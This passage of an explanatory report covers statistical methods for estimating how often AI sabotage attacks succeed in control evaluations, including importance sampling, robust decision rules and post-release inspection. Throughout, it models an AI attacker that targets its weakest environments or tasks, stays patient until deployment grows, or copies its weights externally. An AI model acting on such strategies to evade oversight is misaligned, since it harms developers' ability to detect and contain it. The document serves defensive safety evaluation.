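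The gain in precision could be smaller. In one comparison for a very rare event, 100,000 runs of either method gave an estimate of 20 per million. The standard error was 14 per million with ordinary sampling and 9 per million with the cross-entropy method. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.5 times as many runs to match that precision. O'Kelly and colleagues say their framework is most useful when the model of ordinary traffic is accurate. When it isn't, the search can still find dangerous scenarios, but their estimated probability may be wrong.

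### Importance sampling for language models

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers. They changed a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. The method requires access to the model's weights.

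*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the cross-entropy method on school mathematics problems with about 100,000 versions of each. In three highlighted cases, a single value in the problem accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's failures. For one small model, that value was the fraction 2/7. Sampling such values more often cut the number of problems needed by a factor of up to 156.

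That figure is exceptional. It comes from one model on one kind of problem, with each answer decided by a majority vote of 16 attempts. For the same model and problem, the factor was only 1.06 with four attempts. Voting removes random slips and leaves systematic errors, which are easier to target. Importance sampling gave almost no gain on a problem where the failures were spread across many values, so it would help a control evaluation most if successful attacks were concentrated in a few recognisable kinds of task.

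In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep the original model but allocate samples differently. They pause the model at intervals and group its unfinished answers by how likely each seems to become harmful. They then copy the answers that seem most likely to become harmful, discard some of the others, and adjust the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average. Each estimate covers only one fixed prompt.

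In the first two studies, the researchers knew *P* because a language model assigns an exact probability to every answer it could give, and because they chose the distribution of mathematics problems themselves. Nobody knows how often a hand-written sabotage task would occur in a real deployment. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, deal with this by constructing an artificial distribution of prompts. They then estimate how often commercial models such as GPT-5.4 produce excessively long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. They say the results allow controlled comparisons between models but do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

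### When the sampler misses a danger

Owen (2018) says in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but "can also give infinite variance". Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that a poor estimate can also look precise.

Their proof concerns a system that can fail in two separate regions. Suppose it fails when a quantity that follows a standard bell curve is above 4 or below −3. The chance of failure is about 0.14%, nearly all of it from the lower region. Evaluators who know only about the upper region might centre their samples on 4. With 10,000 samples, they would typically estimate the chance of failure at about 0.003%, which is about 44 times too low, with an apparent standard error of only 2% of the estimate. About one sample in 800 billion would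 fall below −3. That sample would have an enormous weight, so the method is still correct on average over endless repetitions.

A partial remedy is to keep drawing some samples from the ordinary distribution. If 10% of samples come from it, no weight can exceed 10. In this example, those 1,000 ordinary samples would have about a 74% chance of including a failure in the lower region. But they would be no more likely than any other random test of 1,000 cases to find a much rarer danger.

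Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on the risk. They train a classifier to identify a region that includes every failure, even if it also includes some safe cases, and then estimate the probability that a case falls in that region. Their guarantee requires that making conditions more extreme never turns a failure into a success. This is plausible for some driving hazards, such as a shorter distance to the next car. It's harder to defend for sabotage, where a larger code change may offer more places to hide an attack but also attract a closer review.

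### Robust decisions

A developer may have several plausible estimates and no good way to choose between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, describe a rule for this situation. For each action, calculate the expected result under every probability distribution in a plausible set, and choose the action whose lowest expected result is highest. In terms of losses, the rule picks the action *a* with the smallest value of

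max over *P* in *C* of E_*P*[loss(*a*)],

where *C* is the set of plausible distributions. They show that people whose preferences meet certain conditions, including an aversion to uncertainty, choose as if they followed this rule. Conservative Bayesian inference takes a worst case over a set in a similar way, but reports a level of confidence instead of choosing an action.

Suppose the system will attack 100 times and each success causes one unit of loss. Leaving out the vulnerable environment gives up 10 units of benefit, and not deploying gives up 40. The table shows the expected loss against three possible attackers, calculated with the joint bound of 11% for the worst clean environment.

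| Action | Attacks at random | Recognises the weakest environment | Recognises each vulnerable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy in all 20 environments | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Deploy in the 19 clean environments | 10 | up to 21 | up to 110 |
| Do not deploy | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the developer considers only random attacks plausible, the best action is to deploy everywhere. If an attacker might also recognise the weakest environment, the rule favours deploying only in the 19 clean environments, with a worst expected loss of 21. If the attacker might recognise individual tasks, the rule favours not deploying, because about 300 tasks in those environments could still be vulnerable despite the clean tests, more than enough for 100 successful attacks.

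The rule doesn't require a single probability, but it assumes that the set includes the real situation. If the real situation is milder than the worst one in the set, the developer gives up some benefit by following the rule. Brown and Cox's examples are a reason to include attackers who know more than the defender, but they don't establish how much more, and the answer here depends on that.

### Measurement after release

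After release, a developer can sample real tasks, so the estimate no longer depends on a forecast of the task mix. But the developer must still recognise failures, and conditions must stay similar until the next measurement. Deployment simulation includes this sampling, which is how OpenAI learned that its forecast of one rate was 21 times too low.

Measurement after release can also reveal kinds of failure that the plan missed. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and found none. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. They divided a 5% chance of error among the ten kinds, just as the joint bound divides it among 20 environments. On these assumptions, the audit should have noticed any new kind more common than about one in 35,000 replies.

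To measure how often attacks would succeed, the developer has to repeat the control evaluation with recent tasks and current permissions, then update the strata and their weights. Observing ordinary work doesn't measure this, because the system may not be attacking.

The more work a developer inspects, the less harm happens before it reacts. Suppose inspectors check a random 10% of tasks, recognise every successful attack they see and stop the system at once. On average, ten attacks will have succeeded by the time they stop it. If they check 1%, the average is a hundred. Inspection limits harm that the developer can repair, such as a series of corrupted files with saved backups.

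The count can never be less than one, so measurement comes too late to prevent harm that a single success makes permanent. If an attacker has copied a model's weights to an outside computer, discovering the theft doesn't undo it. Measurement is also delayed in practice. Williams and colleagues sampled from the period between 7 and 21 days after GPT-5.4's release. A small initial release would put fewer tasks at risk during that delay, but a patient attacker could behave well until the deployment grew.

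### What each figure is useful for

The next table applies the different approaches to the original test of 1,000 tasks. The percentages are shares of attacks that succeed.

| Estimate | Result | Decision it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Naive average | 5% (3.7% to 6.5%) | How much repair work to plan for, if attacks are random and the task mix stays the same |
| Interval by environment | 0.1% to 25% | Whether to test more environments before expanding to others like them |
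| Worst stratum, all bounds holding together | At least 89% in the vulnerable environment, at most 11% in each of the others | Where to allow the system to work |
| Selective attacker | 46% with partial recognition, 100% with perfect recognition | Whether to deploy when one success would be unacceptable |
| Drift, with 10% of the work new and untested | 4.5% to 14.5% for random attacks | How much new work to allow before testing again |

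These figures describe different situations, so they don't contradict one another, but they aren't interchangeable. The range under drift, for example, would be far too low for an attacker that recognised the new tasks.

### Are worst-case figures too pessimistic?

One objection is that worst-case figures are too pessimistic to guide decisions. In a deployment of 100,000 tasks, a selective attacker could succeed in all of its 100 attacks even if every attack failed in a test of 1,000 independent tasks. That worst case stays at 100 successes until about 3,000 test attacks have failed, and falls to 30 after 10,000. Below about 3,000, excellent and mediocre safeguards have the same worst case, so the figure can't help a developer choose between them.

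O'Kelly and colleagues estimate the probability that a self-driving car will have an accident in ordinary traffic. They call it "unreasonable to ask that the policy be safe under all scenarios", since other drivers can make any car crash.

That average suits traffic because other drivers don't usually search for the situations a particular car handles worst. A selective attacker does look for weaknesses, so the naive average of 5% doesn't estimate what the attacker would achieve.

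The decision also affects which kind of error is more acceptable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared ways of estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion on small language models. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no failures and estimated their probability as zero. Two other methods did better. The first was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The second tended to estimate too high, so it could do better when underestimates counted much more. Parulekar and Liu suggest that the second may be better for auditing catastrophic risks, and the first for applications where false alarms are a serious problem.

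The objection is strongest when the worst case includes attackers that nobody has reason to expect. Evidence about the attacker can rule some of these out. In the 20-environment example, an attacker that recognised vulnerable tasks perfectly would succeed in 100% of its attacks. If it recognised them only as well as Hathidara's trained model recognised its own successes, it would succeed in 15% to 31%. A developer who would deploy at a 31% attack success rate but not at 100% may therefore learn more from measuring how well the system recognises vulnerable tasks than from testing another thousand random tasks.
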